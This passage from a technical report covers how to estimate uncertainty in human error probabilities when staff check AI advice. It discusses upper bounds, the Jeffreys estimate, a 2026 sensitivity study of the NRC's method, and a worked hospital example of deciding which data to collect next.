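An analyst who distrusts all the priors can report an upper bound that doesn't need one. With 3 errors in 20 trials, the 95% upper bound on *a* is about 0.34. When there are no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound.

Another practice is to add an imaginary error to the data. Greco and colleagues describe a HuREX analysis that did this for task types with no recorded failures. For 30 diagnoses without an error, the Jeffreys estimate is 0.016, and adding one imaginary error raises it to 0.048. The adjustment is crude but easy to explain, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a measurement.

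An upper bound on *a* is enough if every value below it would lead to the same decision. If 5% of the advice is wrong, an *a* of 0.34 adds 0.017 to the overall error rate, and a hospital that can tolerate this doesn't need a better estimate. But assuming a high value of *a* isn't always cautious, because it makes the human check look less useful than it may be, which could support an argument for removing the human.

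### Deciding what to measure next

In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) asked how much uncertainty sparse data add to the NRC's current method, and where more data would help. They built a simplified version of the method and generated 21 rows of synthetic data structured like IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC's database. Each row gives the number of errors, the number of trials and the state of the relevant factors. As in the real database, the harsher states have fewer entries.

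The model has two base error probabilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and two multipliers, w₁ and w₂:

HEP = [1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)] × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1)]

Base probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 combine to 0.0298, and multipliers of 2 and 3 combine to 4, so the human error probability (HEP) is 0.0298 × 4, or about 0.12. Radziszewski and Sakurahara gave every unknown a flat prior, updated them together by computer simulation, and calculated the HEP for three combinations of factor states. The 95th percentile was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. They report that this ratio can reach 5 to 10 when a factor's state has fewer than three entries.

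These small ratios depend on the assumption that no multiplier exceeds 5. In the most uncertain of the three cases, one multiplier had no data. A flat prior between 1 and 5 has a 95th percentile four times its 5th, so a lack of data on a multiplier can add only about that much uncertainty. If the range ran to 50, the value that SPAR-H uses for a misleading interface, the ratio would be about 14. The model also has no term for differences between crews. Radziszewski and Sakurahara call their results preliminary and are repeating the analysis with the real method and database.

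Their sensitivity analysis may be more useful than the ratios. For each unknown, they compared the full distribution of the HEP with its distribution when that unknown was held at a fixed value. The larger the difference, the more a better measurement would help. The base probabilities mattered most in the case with both multipliers fixed at 1, while the multipliers with two entries or fewer mattered most in the other two cases.

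A hospital can do a simpler version by hand. Suppose *q* is between 0.04 and 0.06, *b* is between 0.015 and 0.025, and *a* has the Jeffreys interval of 0.06 to 0.31. Changing one quantity at a time, with the others at their central values, moves the overall error rate by:

| Quantity | Range | Change in overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.06 to 0.31 | 0.013 |
| *b* | 0.015 to 0.025 | 0.010 |
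| *q* | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.003 |

The hospital should therefore collect more cases of wrong advice first. If 60 more trials brought the total to 12 errors in 80, the interval for *a* would shrink to 0.09–0.22 and its effect to about 0.007. After that, collecting cases with right advice would be more useful.

A sensitivity analysis can rank only the quantities that are in the model. If the model has a single error rate for "operator with AI", the results may show a need for more data on fatigue or noise, but they can't show a need for an experiment in which the AI gives wrong advice. The programme therefore has to separate *a* from *b* in the model before running the analysis.
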